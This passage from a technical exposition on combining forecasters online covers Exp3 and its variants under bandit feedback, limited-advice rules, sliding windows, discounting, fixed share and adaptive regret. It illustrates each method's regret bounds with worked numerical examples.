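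Weights based on total losses recover slowly after a forecaster does badly, even with better constants. In exponential weights with a fixed rate, a forecaster that has fallen 20 units behind must win back all 20 before its weight equals the leader's again. At the rate of 0.43 from the earlier example, a 20-unit deficit makes its weight about 5,000 times smaller than the leader's. The second-order rules can be slower still. Pfitzner, Wintenberger and Mestre (2026), in *Contribution of Expert Aggregation to Temperature Prediction Part II*, found that BOA soon lost the ability to use forecasters with a consistent bias, including some that were right during a cold spell when the others were too warm. They attribute this to the squared penalty, which favours forecasters that stay close to the combination, and to the learning rates, which favour those with low total losses. As a result, a forecaster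 with a poor past cannot regain much weight in the few days when it is needed.

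## Exp3 when only one forecaster's error is seen

Exponential weights need every forecaster's loss, so they can't be used under bandit feedback, where a user who buys one of ten forecasts a day doesn't see the other nine forecasters' errors. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues solved this in *The Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandit Problem* (2002) with Exp3, short for "exponential-weight algorithm for exploration and exploitation". Exploitation means using the forecaster that looks best so far, and exploration means trying the others in case one is better. Exp3 keeps the exponential formula but replaces the missing losses with estimates.

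Sato and Ito (2025), in *Fast EXP3 Algorithms*, give the form that is now standard. Every weight starts at 1, and each round has four steps:

1. Divide each weight by the sum of the weights, which gives forecaster $i$ a probability $p_{i,t}$.
2. Draw one forecaster at random with these probabilities and issue its forecast.
3. When the outcome arrives, compute that forecaster's loss and divide it by the probability of the draw. Every other forecaster gets an estimated loss of zero.
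4. Multiply the chosen forecaster's weight by $e^{-\eta\hat\ell_{i,t}}$, where $\hat\ell_{i,t}$ is the estimate from step 3, and leave the other weights alone.

The 2002 original used rewards instead of losses and added some extra random draws, for reasons that come up below.

The draw in step 2 must be random. If the choice were predictable, an adversary could give a loss of 1 to the forecaster the rule is about to use and 0 to the other nine. The rule would lose $T$ in total, while the best of the ten would lose at most $T/10$. With full information, a weighted average of all ten forecasts prevents this, but someone who buys a single forecast cannot average.

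### Dividing by the probability

Step 3 is an example of *importance weighting*. A survey that interviews one household in ten counts each answer ten times, and Exp3 does the same with losses. The estimate is *unbiased*, meaning that its average over the possible draws equals the true loss:

$$\mathbb E[\hat\ell_{i,t}]=p_{i,t}\cdot\frac{\ell_{i,t}}{p_{i,t}}+(1-p_{i,t})\cdot0=\ell_{i,t}.$$

Any single estimate can be far off, though. Its variance is

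$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\ell_{i,t})=\ell_{i,t}^2\left(\frac1{p_{i,t}}-1\right).$$

Exp3's estimate of a forecaster's loss gets noisier as the probability of selecting that forecaster falls. If the true loss is 0.5 and the probability is one half, the estimate is either 1 or 0, with a standard deviation of 0.5. At a probability of 0.1, the estimate is either 5 or 0, with a standard deviation of 1.5. At 0.01, it is either 50 or 0, with a standard deviation of about 5.

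A loss common to all forecasters adds to the noise. With full information it cancels out of the weights, but Exp3 counts it only against the forecaster in use. Suppose all ten forecasters lose 0.9 on the first of 100 days. With the learning rate derived below, 0.068, the chosen forecaster's share drops from 10% to 5.7%, although it did no worse than the rest. This is a serious drawback in forecasting, where a cold snap or a new virus variant can raise every forecaster's error at once.

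### What the missing losses cost

The regret bound follows from the argument for exponential weights, applied to the estimated losses. These have no ceiling, so the proof uses the inequality $e^{-x}\le1-x+x^2/2$ in place of Hoeffding's lemma. For any forecaster $j$ it gives

$$\sum_{t}\sum_i p_{i,t}\hat\ell_{i,t}-\sum_t\hat\ell_{j,t}\;\le\;\frac{\ln N}{\eta}+\frac\eta2\sum_t\sum_i p_{i,t}\hat\ell_{i,t}^{\,2}.$$

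In the first sum, only the chosen forecaster has a non-zero estimate, and its probability cancels, leaving the loss that the rule incurred. The expected value of the second sum is forecaster $j$'s true total loss, because the estimates are unbiased.

The last sum carries the cost of bandit feedback. If the rule draws forecaster $i$, that round contributes $\ell_{i,t}^2/p_{i,t}$, which may be huge, but this happens only with probability $p_{i,t}$. The expected contribution is therefore $\sum_i\ell_{i,t}^2$, which is at most $N$ when losses lie between 0 and 1. With full information it would have been at most 1. For losses that don't depend on the draws, the expected regret is then

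$$\mathbb E[R_T]\;\le\;\frac{\ln N}{\eta}+\frac{\eta NT}{2},$$

and the best rate, $\eta=\sqrt{2\ln N/(NT)}$, turns this into

$$\mathbb E[R_T]\le\sqrt{2\,T N\ln N}.$$

For ten forecasters and 100 rounds, the bound is about 68, against 10.7 with full information. It is 6.3 times as large because the missing losses contribute a factor of $\sqrt{10}\approx3.2$ and the cruder inequality contributes a factor of 2. That inequality would also double the full-information bound if used there.

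The difference is larger when measured in time. To guarantee an average regret of 0.1 a round, exponential weights need 115 rounds and Exp3 needs about 4,600. With daily forecasts, that is less than four months for exponential weights and more than twelve years for Exp3.

Under any algorithm, the worst-case regret has to grow with $\sqrt N$, where $N$ is the size of the pool, whereas the full-information bound grows with $\sqrt{\ln N}$. Auer and colleagues proved that for any algorithm and any $T\ge N$, some random process for the losses makes the expected regret at least $\sqrt{NT}/20$. In the example this is only 1.6, so the constants in the upper and lower bounds are far apart.

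### Ten forecasters and ten rounds

With losses between 0 and 1, regret over $T$ rounds cannot exceed $T$. The bound for Exp3 is at least that large until $T$ exceeds $2N\ln N$, which is about 46 rounds for ten forecasters. Sato and Ito call running Exp3 for fewer rounds "almost meaningless" as far as the guarantee goes. Over ten rounds the bound is 21.5, more than twice the largest possible regret. Even if every forecaster were equally likely to be drawn each round, ten rounds would miss three or four of the ten on average.

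The weights are unstable over such a short period. For $N=T=10$, the formula gives $\eta\approx0.215$. Suppose the user scores forecasters by *reward*, defined as 1 minus the loss, and the first forecaster drawn earns a reward of 1. It had a 0.1 probability of being drawn, so its estimated reward is 10. The update multiplies its weight by $e^{2.15}$, or about 8.6, and its share rises from 10% to 49% after one draw.

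When all ten results are available, the same reward multiplies the weight by only $e^{0.215}$, about 1.24. The forecaster's share would rise to only 12% even if the other nine all earned 0, and the shares would stay equal if they all earned 1. Exp3 raises the share to 49% in either case, because its update uses only the one observed reward.

Suppose the ten forecasters are equally good and always earn 1. If the second draw picks the same forecaster as the first, its share rises to 60%. If it picks another, whose probability has fallen to 5.7%, the estimated reward is 17.6 and that forecaster's share rises to 72%. These differences in share come entirely from the random draws, so they are not evidence of skill.

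### Losses, rewards and forced exploration

With full information, it makes no difference whether the rule adds up losses or rewards, because the constant 1 cancels. Under bandit feedback it does matter, because every forecaster the rule didn't draw gets an estimate of zero, which is the best possible loss but the worst possible reward. The next table gives the chosen forecaster's share after the first of the ten rounds, with $\eta=0.215$.

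| Rule | After a perfect forecast (loss 0, reward 1) | After the worst forecast (loss 1, reward 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Exp3 with losses | 10% | 1.3% |
| Exp3 with rewards, no extra draws | 49% | 10% |
| All losses known, the other nine do the opposite | 12% | 8.2% |

In the loss form, drawing a forecaster can never raise its share, so the rule keeps shifting weight towards forecasters it hasn't drawn recently. In the reward form, a draw can only raise the share, so an early success makes further draws of the same forecaster more likely. Auer and colleagues warn that the algorithm could then miss a good option if its first few rewards were low and its later, larger rewards went unobserved.

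Their remedy is to make a fraction $\gamma$ of the draws evenly at random:

$$p_{i,t}=(1-\gamma)\frac{w_{i,t}}{\sum_j w_{j,t}}+\frac{\gamma}{N}.$$

The proof also needs the extra draws. The weights now grow by a factor $e^{x}$ with $x=\gamma\hat r_{i,t}/N$, where $\hat r_{i,t}$ is the reward divided by its probability. The proof replaces $e^x$ with $1+x+(e-2)x^2$, which is a valid upper limit only for $x\le1$. In the ten-round example $x$ was 2.15, so $e^x$ was 8.6 but the replacement was only 6.5. The extra draws keep every probability at or above $\gamma/N$, so estimated rewards are at most $N/\gamma$ and $x$ is at most 1. In the loss form the exponent is never positive. Lecture notes from the University of Washington say this is why $\gamma$ can be zero in that form, and add that the constant in the bound is slightly better.

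The original theorem bounds the expected regret by $2.63\sqrt{TN\ln N}$, with

$$\gamma=\min\left\{1,\sqrt{\frac{N\ln N}{(e-1)T}}\right\}.$$

For ten forecasters and ten rounds, this formula gives $\gamma=1$, so every draw is evenly random and past errors never affect which forecaster is chosen. For 100 rounds, 37% of the draws are still evenly random, and the bound is 126, which is again more than the largest possible regret. The original bound falls below the largest possible regret only after about 158 rounds.

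A sharper version of the bound replaces $T$ with the best forecaster's total reward, which helps when that total is small. It helps little in forecasting, because a good forecaster has small losses and therefore a total reward close to $T$.

### One run instead of the average

All these bounds are averages over the algorithm's random draws, but a forecasting office gets only one run. In the original algorithm, for long series, the variance of a single estimated reward can be of order $\sqrt T$, ignoring the dependence on $N$. Over $T$ rounds the variances add up to about $T^{3/2}$, so Auer and colleagues estimate that the regret in an unlucky run might be as large as $T^{3/4}$. For 10,000 rounds, that is on the order of 1,000, compared with 100 for $\sqrt T$.

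Their modified algorithm, *Exp3.P*, adds a bonus to every forecaster's estimated reward in every round:

$$\frac{\alpha}{p_{i,t}\sqrt{NT}},$$

where $\alpha$ depends on how confident the user wants to be. The bonus is largest for forecasters with small probabilities, whose estimates are the least reliable. With high probability the inflated totals are at least as large as the true ones, so a good forecaster is unlikely to disappear through bad luck. For a 95% guarantee with ten forecasters and 10,000 rounds, the 2002 theorem limits the regret to about 7,400. Later proofs for the same method brought this down to about 3,700.

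Exp3.P still needs to choose a forecaster uniformly at random in some rounds. With $\gamma$ from the original Exp3 formula, ten forecasters and 10,000 rounds, it would do so about 366 times. If one forecaster is good and nine are useless, about 330 of those draws would pick a useless forecaster, however clear the ranking has become.

*Exp3-IX* gets a high-probability guarantee without these draws. Neu (2015), in *Explore no more*, returns to losses and makes one small change to the estimate for the chosen forecaster:

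$$\tilde\ell_{i,t}=\frac{\ell_{i,t}}{p_{i,t}+\gamma}.$$

IX stands for *implicit exploration*, which Kocák, Neu, Valko and Munos had introduced for a related problem. For ten forecasters and 10,000 rounds, Neu's formula $\gamma=\eta/2$ gives $\gamma=0.0034$. A forecaster with probability 0.1 and loss 1 then has an estimated loss of 9.7 instead of 10, a negligible change. For a forecaster with probability 0.001 and the same loss, the estimate falls from 1,000 to 228.

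The estimates are now too low on average, especially for the forecasters that the rule rarely uses. These forecasters look better than they are and keep a little more weight, which has much the same effect as extra draws. *Bandits on graphs and structures* (2026) describes the method as "merely pretending to explore". Implicit exploration reduces the variance by distorting the loss estimates, rather than the draw probabilities as explicit exploration does.

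If the user fixes the confidence level at 95% in advance, Neu's bound for the same example is about 2,060, a little over half the best earlier figure but about three times the 679 that ordinary Exp3 guarantees on average. Neither repair helps with short series, because these high-probability bounds are all above 100 over 100 rounds.

### Buying a few forecasts each round

Many budgets would stretch to two or three forecasts a day. Seldin, Bartlett and Crammer (2013), in *Advice-Efficient Prediction with Expert Advice*, studied this middle case, now usually known as *prediction with limited advice*. Their rule draws one forecaster according to the weights and issues its forecast, as Exp3 does. It then picks $M-1$ others evenly at random, only to score them. The estimated loss of each of these $M$ forecasters is its loss divided by the probability that it would be among them:

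$$p_{i,t}+(1-p_{i,t})\frac{M-1}{N-1}.$$

When $T$ is known and the learning rate is fixed, their proof bounds the expected regret by $\sqrt{2(N/M)T\ln N}$. The next table applies this bound to ten forecasters.

| Losses observed per round | Bound for 100 rounds | Rounds before the bound says anything | Largest factor applied to a loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68 | 46 | no limit |
| 2 | 48 | 23 | 9 |
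| 3 | 39 | 15 | 4.5 |
| 5 | 30 | 9 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 21 | 5 | 1 |

The last row is full information with the cruder constant, so 10.7 is still the right figure for comparison there. Seeing a second forecast's error each round makes the biggest difference to stability. When only one is seen, a forecaster's probability can become arbitrarily small and its estimated loss arbitrarily large. A second gives every forecaster at least a one-in-nine chance of being scored in each round, so the estimate multiplies a loss by no more than nine. Seldin and colleagues point out that high-probability guarantees then need no further smoothing of the kind used in Exp3.P.

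With two forecasts, the rule can also average them. For squared error, the loss of the midpoint equals the average loss of the two forecasts minus a quarter of the squared gap between them. *Constant Regret for Sequence Prediction with Limited Advice* (Saad and Blanchard, 2023) uses this reduction for the exp-concave losses of the previous section, which have enough curvature. If the rule combines at least two forecasts and observes at least three losses per round, its regret has a bound that does not depend on $T$. If it observes only one loss per round, its worst-case regret again grows with $\sqrt{NT}$, however many forecasts it combines.

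Blanchard (2023), in *Prediction with expert advice under budget constraints*, explains that the rule estimates the difference between two forecasters' losses on the same day, so a bad day for everyone cancels out, as it does with full information. The estimate has little noise when the two forecasts are close, because their losses differ little. The noise grows as the forecasts move apart, but so does the benefit of taking their midpoint. When three or more losses are observed, the limit is of order $(N/M)\ln N$.

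A related result applies when the user studies the forecasters over $T$ independent rounds and then settles on a fixed combination. Saad and Blanchard (2021), in *Fast rates for prediction with limited expert advice*, showed that with two forecasts per round, the gap between that combination's expected loss and the best forecaster's can be kept to order $1/T$, up to logarithmic factors. With one forecast per round, the worst-case gap shrinks only like $1/\sqrt T$. Their method drops any forecaster that another has clearly beaten, then averages two of those that remain. In the full-information version, it picks the two that disagree most. Independence between rounds is a strong assumption for a time series, so the result is better evidence for the value of seeing a second forecast than for performance on any particular electricity or weather record.

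The number of purchases can also vary from day to day. In *Prediction with Limited Advice and Multiarmed Bandits with Paid Observations* (2014), each observed loss costs an amount $c$, and the payments count towards the regret. A rough calculation shows what to expect. Buying all $N$ losses on a random fraction $\varepsilon$ of the days costs $cN\varepsilon T$, and the regret from the remaining ignorance is of order $\sqrt{T\ln N/\varepsilon}$. Choosing $\varepsilon$ to make these equal gives a total of order

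$$(cN\ln N)^{1/3}\,T^{2/3},$$

which matches the main term of the proven bound. The same paper has lower bounds which show that, apart from logarithms, no method can improve on this in the worst case. *Best-of-Both Worlds for linear contextual bandits with paid observations* (2025) reaches the same $T^{2/3}$ growth when the best choice may depend on side information, such as the season.

### When a forecaster's loss is really missing

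A user can score any saved forecast once the outcome is known, so bandit feedback arises only when the user doesn't have the other forecasts. Seldin and colleagues give the example of financial advisers who charge for each opinion. Saad and Blanchard add patients who can't see every available doctor, and prediction models that take so long to run that computing time is the main constraint. Exp3 suits such cases if the user can get only one forecast per round and the series is long. If the user can get two or three, the limited-advice rules are better.

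Some of these losses can still be observed later. Blanchard separates the cost of consulting a forecaster before the event from the cost of observing its loss afterwards, which may be much lower. A model that is too slow for the morning deadline can run overnight on the data available that morning, so its loss arrives a day late. An adviser may publish last month's forecasts for free. In both cases the user can issue one forecaster's forecast at a time and still learn from every forecaster's loss with ordinary exponential weights.

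*Label-efficient prediction* is a different problem, in which the user has all the forecasts but must request the true value, for instance by paying for a laboratory test. *Minimizing regret with label-efficient prediction* shows that the regret per round can shrink to zero even if the number of requests grows only slightly faster than the logarithm of the number of rounds. Each request reveals every forecaster's loss, so the user does not need to estimate one forecaster's loss from a draw of another.

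Whether a bandit rule makes sense in applied work, such as the epidemic study with ten models, depends on whether the user can score every forecast. Anyone who uses Exp3's probabilities as weights in an average of ten forecasts must have all ten, and can score them all when the outcome arrives. Over 100 days that gives 1,000 losses, of which Exp3 would use 100 and ignore 900. Exp3's regret bound still holds, but exponential weights uses all 1,000 losses, which gives less noisy weights and a better bound.

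Saving computing time is not a good reason either, at least for a small pool. A direct implementation of Exp3 takes time proportional to $N$ in each round, which is negligible for ten forecasters. For huge pools, Sato and Ito showed in December 2025 how to run exactly the same algorithm faster. They store the weights in a binary tree whose branches hold partial sums, so a draw and an update each involve about $\log_2N$ entries, or 20 for a million options. A second method takes an average time per round that does not depend on the size of the pool.

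These savings matter for automated systems that make millions of choices, but a faster update doesn't reduce the number of rounds that learning takes. With 1,000 forecasters, the bound for Exp3 gives no useful guarantee until about 13,800 rounds, or nearly 38 years of daily forecasts.

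## How far back to look when the best forecaster changes

Suppose forecaster A's loss is 0.3 lower than B's in each of 100 rounds, and then B's is 0.3 lower than A's in every round. Exponential weights based on the full history favour A for another 100 rounds. If A had led for 1,000 rounds, they would favour A for another 1,000. Weights based on only the last 20 rounds become equal 10 rounds after the switch, when half of those 20 rounds come from each period, whether A had led for 100 rounds or 1,000.

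With a look-back window of $W$ rounds, the weights are

$$w_{i,t+1}=\frac{\exp\left(-\eta\sum_{s=t-W+1}^{t}\ell_{i,s}\right)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp\left(-\eta\sum_{s=t-W+1}^{t}\ell_{j,s}\right)}.$$

After each round the newest loss enters the sum and the oldest drops out, so the weights can jump when a large loss leaves the sum. Suppose one temperature model's loss on the day of a cold snap is one unit larger than another's. With a learning rate of 0.43, this changes the ratio of their weights by a factor of 1.5 that day. The ratio changes back in a single step $W$ days later, even if the weather is normal by then.

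The window length $W$ and the learning rate $\eta$ together determine how far the weights depart from equal. If forecaster A's average loss over the window is lower than B's by $d$, A's weight is $e^{\eta Wd}$ times B's. With $\eta=0.43$ and $d=0.05$, a ten-round window gives a ratio of 1.24, and a forecaster with that lead over nine others with equal losses gets 12% of the weight instead of 10%. A 144-round window gives a ratio of 22 and a weight of 71%. A short window with a small learning rate therefore stays close to the plain average. A test that shortens $W$ and keeps $\eta$ fixed changes both how quickly the weights can move and how far they depart from equal. Some implementations use the average loss over the window instead of the sum, which makes the ratio $e^{\eta d}$ for every $W$, so the same test would give different results.

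### How long a window has to be

A short window also reacts quickly to noise. Suppose A's loss is lower than B's by $d$ per round on average, and the difference has standard deviation $\sigma$ from round to round. Over $W$ independent rounds, A's expected lead is $Wd$ and the noise in that lead is $\sigma\sqrt W$. The lead equals the noise at $W=(\sigma/d)^2$ and is twice the noise at four times that length. The next table uses $d=0.05$ and $\sigma=0.3$, and its last column assumes that the summed differences are roughly normally distributed.

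| Window | Expected lead | Noise | Chance that the better forecaster is ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 rounds | 0.5 | 0.95 | 70% |
| 36 rounds | 1.8 | 1.8 | 84% |
| 144 rounds | 7.2 | 3.6 | 98% |

The required window is inversely proportional to the square of the gap. At $d=0.3$, as in the opening example, the lead is twice the noise after four rounds, but forecasters in a sensible pool often differ by much less. Losses on consecutive days are also seldom independent. If each day's loss difference has a correlation of 0.5 with the previous day's, and the correlation halves with every further day, the variance of a long sum triples, so the required windows of 36 and 144 rounds become 108 and 432.

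The worst-case learning rate doesn't filter out this noise. With $\eta=\sqrt{8\ln N/W}$, the noise in the log weight ratio has a standard deviation of $\sigma\sqrt{8\ln N}$, whatever the window length $W$. For ten forecasters and $\sigma=0.3$, this is 1.29, so one standard deviation of luck gives one of two equally good forecasters 3.6 times the weight of the other.

The window must also be much shorter than the time one forecaster stays best. If A and B alternate as the better forecaster every $S$ rounds and $W$ is no longer than $S$, the windowed weights favour the wrong one for about $W/2$ rounds after each swap. At $W=S$ they are wrong half the time. For the weights from a 144-round window to be wrong at most 10% of the time, each forecaster must stay best for at least 720 rounds, or nearly two years of daily forecasts. The gain is also modest, since moving all the weight from an equal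 split to the better of two forecasters lowers the average loss by $d/2$, or 0.025 a round, before counting any benefit from errors that cancel.

### What is proved about the hard window

The main result about a window with a sharp cut-off is negative. Schneider and Vodrahalli (2024), in *Online Learning with Bounded Recall*, showed that running exponential weights on only the last $W$ losses can cost about 1/18 of a unit a round against the best single forecaster, however long the window and the series. Their example works like this for a window of 60 rounds and a rate high enough to put nearly all the weight on the window's leader:

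1. For 60 rounds A loses 0 and B loses 1. The rule follows A.
2. For 40 rounds A loses 1 and B loses 0. The rule stays with A for the first 30 of these rounds and loses 30, then moves to B.
3. For 20 rounds A loses 0 and B loses 1. The window still contains 40 rounds that favour B, so the rule stays with B and loses 20.
4. For 60 rounds both lose 0. This clears the window, and the sequence starts again.

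The rule loses 50 in each cycle of 180 rounds and A loses 40, so the rule's regret grows by 10 per cycle, in proportion to the length of the series.

A lower learning rate causes a different problem. If A loses 0 and B loses 1 in every round, full-history weighting drives B's weight towards zero, but with a window of $W$ rounds, A's weight never exceeds $e^{\eta W}$ times B's. With $\eta W=1$, B always keeps at least 27% of the weight, so the rule loses at least 0.27 a round. Gatmiry and Schneider (2024), in *Adversarial Online Learning with Temporal Feedback Graphs*, restate the result for two forecasters and a window one tenth as long as the series, where the worst-case regret is proportional to $T$ for any learning rate.

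The rule's weakness is that it ignores the order of the losses inside the window. Schneider and Vodrahalli prove that any rule that ignores this order and applies the same formula in each round has a worst-case regret per round that stays above some positive constant. Their result also covers the windowed weights of Bates and Granger, which depend only on sums of squared errors, provided that regret is calculated from the weighted average of the forecasters' losses.

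A rule with limited memory can still achieve low regret. A rule that runs ordinary exponential weights and restarts every $W$ rounds never uses a loss older than $W$ rounds, and its regret per round is at most $\sqrt{\ln N/(2W)}$. For ten forecasters and $W=100$, this bound is 0.107. No rule limited to the last $W$ losses can improve on the bound by more than a constant factor, because $W$ observations are too few to detect a gap between forecasters much smaller than $1/\sqrt W$.

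Restarting sets the weights back to equal on a fixed timetable, even if nothing has changed. Schneider and Vodrahalli avoid this with a rule they call *average restart*. In each round it computes $W$ sets of exponential weights, the first from the last loss only, the second from the last two, and so on up to the last $W$, then averages the sets. The newest loss affects all $W$ sets and the oldest affects just one, so a loss has less influence as it ages. The guarantee is the same as for periodic restarts. In their simulations with changing data, rules with limited memory often did better than the full-history versions.

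These results concern the worst case, and real series don't usually follow a cycle that matches the user's window. But the results do mean that a hard window lacks the kind of general guarantee that several alternatives have, and those alternatives are just as easy to program.

### Discounting, restarts and fixed share

*Discounting* changes the update to

$$w_{i,t+1}\;\propto\;\big(w_{i,t}\,e^{-\eta\,\ell_{i,t}}\big)^{\beta},$$

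with a discount factor $\beta$ slightly below 1. Raising the weights to the power $\beta$ pulls them towards equality. A loss that is $k$ rounds old when the next forecast is due counts with a factor of $\beta^k$, and these factors add up to about $1/(1-\beta)$, which serves as the length of the memory. For $\beta=0.95$ it is 20 rounds.

In the opening example, this discounting reaches equal weights 14 rounds after the swap. The 20-round window took only 10 but is noisier. Discounting has the same ratio of lead to noise as a hard window of $(1+\beta)/(1-\beta)$ rounds, which is 39 rounds for $\beta=0.95$. A window that long would take 20 rounds to reach equal weights, so discounting is faster for the same precision.

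The basic proof for exponential weights carries over with one extra inequality. If $h_t$ is again the weighted average loss, then for every forecaster $i$ and at every time $T$,

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\beta^{T-t}(h_t-\ell_{i,t})\;\le\;\frac{\ln N}{\eta}+\frac{\eta}{8(1-\beta)}.$$

At the best rate, the right-hand side is $B=\sqrt{\ln N/(2(1-\beta))}$, the ordinary bound with the memory length in place of $T$. Gravin and colleagues give the same upper bound for the opposite kind of discounting, in which later rounds count for less because the game may end at any moment.

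A user who expects changes will want a limit on *switching regret*, the regret against the best sequence of forecasters that changes at most $m$ times. Adding up the discounted bound over the $m+1$ spells of that sequence gives at most

$$B\,\big[(m+1)+(1-\beta)(T-m-1)\big]+\frac{m\beta}{1-\beta}.$$

The last term arises because a forecaster that has just become the best may have a very poor record, and the rule gives it little weight until that record fades. With ten forecasters, 1,000 rounds, five switches and $\beta=0.95$, the bound is about 360.

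*Restarts* have a similar limit. With blocks of $M$ rounds, each block costs at most $\sqrt{M\ln N/2}$ against its best forecaster. In a block that contains a switch, the rule can lose up to $M$ more, because no single forecaster matches the sequence there. The total is

$$\frac TM\sqrt{\frac{M\ln N}{2}}+mM.$$

In the same example, the best block length is about 23 rounds and the bound is about 340. This calculation assumes the user knows the number of switches.

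*Fixed share*, which Mark Herbster and Manfred Warmuth introduced in 1998, never discards the record. After each ordinary update, every forecaster gives up a fraction $\alpha$ of its weight, and the rule distributes the total equally:

$$w_{i,t+1}=(1-\alpha)\,\tilde w_{i,t+1}+\frac{\alpha}{N},$$

where $\tilde w_{i,t+1}$ is the weight after the ordinary update. No weight can fall below $\alpha/N$, so a forecaster never has more than a limited amount of ground to make up. With two forecasters, $\eta=0.6$ and $\alpha=0.005$, B overtakes A 21 rounds after the swap in the opening example. It would take the same time if A had led for 1,000 rounds.

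Herbster and Warmuth's rule gives exactly the weights that would result from treating every possible *sequence* of forecasters as a forecaster in its own right, with starting weights that favour sequences with few changes. With ten forecasters there are roughly $8\times10^{18}$ ways to place five switches in 1,000 rounds and name a forecaster for each spell. The logarithm of that number is only 44, and the regret depends on the logarithm. Shalizi, Klinkner and colleagues (2011), in *Adapting to Non-stationarity with Growing Expert Ensembles*, give the bound as being of order

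$$\sqrt{T\left[(m+1)\ln N+(T-1)\,H\!\left(\frac{m}{T-1}\right)\right]},\qquad H(p)=-p\ln p-(1-p)\ln(1-p).$$

The sharp version halves the expression under the root, apart from a negligible term, and uses $\alpha=m/(T-1)$. In the example, $\alpha=0.005$, $\eta=0.60$ and the bound is about 150.

| Rule, with ten forecasters and five switches | Bound for 1,000 rounds | Bound for 10,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|
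| Discounting, $\beta=0.95$ and $0.99$ | 360 | 1,630 |
| Restarts, blocks of 23 and 105 rounds | 340 | 1,570 |
| Fixed share | 150 | 530 |

With the best settings, the first two bounds grow in proportion to $T^{2/3}$, while the bound for fixed share grows only slightly faster than $\sqrt T$. Fixed share also benefits more from squared error. Jun and Ohn note that its switching regret for mixable losses is of order $m\ln(NT)$, with no square root of $T$. If errors never exceed 1, the bound for the 1,000 rounds is about 91 with the ordinary weighted average and 23 with Vovk's formula.

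These figures are still large compared with the possible gains. A bound of 150 over 1,000 rounds allows a regret of 0.15 a round, three times the gap of 0.05 in the noise calculation. Ordinary exponential weights with a full history guarantee a regret of at most 34 against the best single forecaster. Fixed share therefore has the stronger guarantee only if the best switching sequence beats the best single forecaster by more than 116 in total. On a series with small or brief changes, the theory gives no reason to prefer fixed share.

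### When an earlier favourite returns

Fixed share takes some weight from each forecaster and spreads it over the whole pool, including forecasters that have never done well. If the same few keep taking turns as the best, such as a summer model and a winter model, it makes sense to give most of that weight to forecasters that have led before. Bousquet and Warmuth (2002), in *Tracking a Small Set of Experts by Mixing Past Posteriors*, do this by mixing the current weights with those from earlier rounds. In the simplest version, a fraction $\alpha$ of the new weights comes from the plain average of all past weights, which takes little memory. A second version favours recent rounds by giving past weights a mixing coefficient inversely proportional to their age.

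A test of the rules on artificial data used 20,000 forecasters and 1,400 rounds. The best forecaster changed every 200 rounds, in the order 1, 2, 1, 2, 3, 1, 2. Full-history weights settled on forecaster 1 and stayed there. Fixed share recovered after every change but incurred about the same extra loss each time. Mixing past weights incurred less extra loss whenever a previously best forecaster became best again.

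In a second experiment, the best forecaster alternated between one that led for 200 rounds and another that led for 50. Fixed share did worse than full-history weights because each short spell ended before the second forecaster's weight could grow. Fixed share therefore has an effective minimum spell length too, even though it has no window. With mixing, each short spell left the second forecaster's weight a little higher, and after five of them the rule could switch in time.

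The benefit of mixing depends on the number of forecasters, $N$. Each switch adds $\ln N$ to the bound for fixed share, for finding the new forecaster. This term is 9.9 for 20,000 forecasters but only 2.3 for ten. Mixing replaces most of these terms with terms for locating an earlier round. With ten forecasters, 1,000 rounds and five switches between the same two forecasters, the bounds for a mixable loss, before dividing by the learning rate, are about 45 for fixed share and 73 for the version of mixing that favours recent weights. The bounds therefore give no reason to use mixing with ten forecasters, although the experiments suggest that it may help if the changes follow a regular pattern.

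### Switching with one observed loss per round

Under bandit feedback, a forecaster that the rule has stopped using can improve without anyone noticing. Auer and colleagues proposed *Exp3.S* in the same 2002 paper as Exp3. It keeps the importance-weighted estimates and the random exploration, and after every round adds a small fraction of the total weight to each forecaster, much as fixed share does. With $\alpha=1/T$ and a suitable amount of exploration, its expected switching regret is at most

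$$2\sqrt{e-1}\,\sqrt{NT\big((m+1)\ln(NT)+e\big)}.$$

Omar Besbes, Yonatan Gur and Assaf Zeevi proposed *Rexp3*, which restarts Exp3 at regular intervals. They measured change by the total movement $V$ of the expected rewards over the $T$ rounds instead of the number of switches. If the intervals have length of order $(N\ln N)^{1/3}(T/V)^{2/3}$, the regret is at most of order $(VN\ln N)^{1/3}T^{2/3}$, even against a comparator that picks the best of the $N$ options in every round.

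In the example with ten forecasters and five switches, neither rule has a useful guarantee over 1,000 rounds, because both regret bounds exceed the largest possible regret of 1,000. The bound is about 2,000 for Exp3.S and about 1,160 for the loss form of Exp3 restarted every 77 rounds. The Exp3.S bound drops below the largest possible regret only after about 4,600 rounds. A user who can score every forecast has even less reason to choose a bandit rule when the best forecaster changes than when it stays the same.

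### A guarantee for every stretch of the series

Switching regret is defined for a given number of switches, which nobody knows in advance. *Adaptive regret* is defined without that number, as the largest regret against a single forecaster over any unbroken stretch of rounds. A small value means the rule did nearly as well as the best single forecaster in every season and every crisis, not only over the whole series.

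Fixed share has a guarantee of this kind. Every forecaster enters any stretch with a weight of at least $\alpha/N$, so the usual proof can start at the first round of that stretch. For losses between 0 and 1 and a stretch of $L$ rounds, the regret is at most

$$\frac{\ln(N/\alpha)+2\alpha L}{\eta}+\frac{\eta L}{8},\qquad \alpha\le\tfrac12.$$

With ten forecasters and both parameters set for $L=100$, the regret bound is about 21 for every stretch of 100 rounds. A rule that restarted at the beginning of the stretch would have a bound of 10.7, so not knowing when the change will come roughly doubles the bound.

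Liu, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient conformal prediction intervals for time series*, turn a bound like this into a recipe for both parameters. The user first chooses a local time scale $L$. In the bound, $\alpha$ appears only in $\ln(N/\alpha)+2\alpha L$, which is smallest at

$$\alpha=\frac1{2L}.$$

Their version of the bound has $\eta LV$ as its last term, where $V$ is the average squared loss under the current weights, because their losses have no fixed ceiling. Minimising over the learning rate then gives

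$$\eta=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2NL)+1}{LV}}.$$

$V$ depends on data the user hasn't seen yet, so the user fixes it at 1.3533, a value from an idealised calculation. $L$ sets the length of the stretch for which the guarantee is tightest, though the bound also holds for shorter and longer stretches. It is not a look-back window, because the method never discards old losses.

Their method, *PID-Expert aggregation*, combines the widths of prediction intervals instead of point forecasts. The "forecasters" all share one point forecast, and each puts its own range around it that should contain the outcome 90% of the time. Each is a proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller, a type common in engineering. It widens its range after a miss, narrows it after a hit, corrects for a build-up of misses and adds a prediction of the next error. The controllers differ in how strongly they react. A controller's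 loss is the width of its range, divided by a typical width, plus a penalty if the outcome fell outside the range. The penalty rises when the combined range misses too often.

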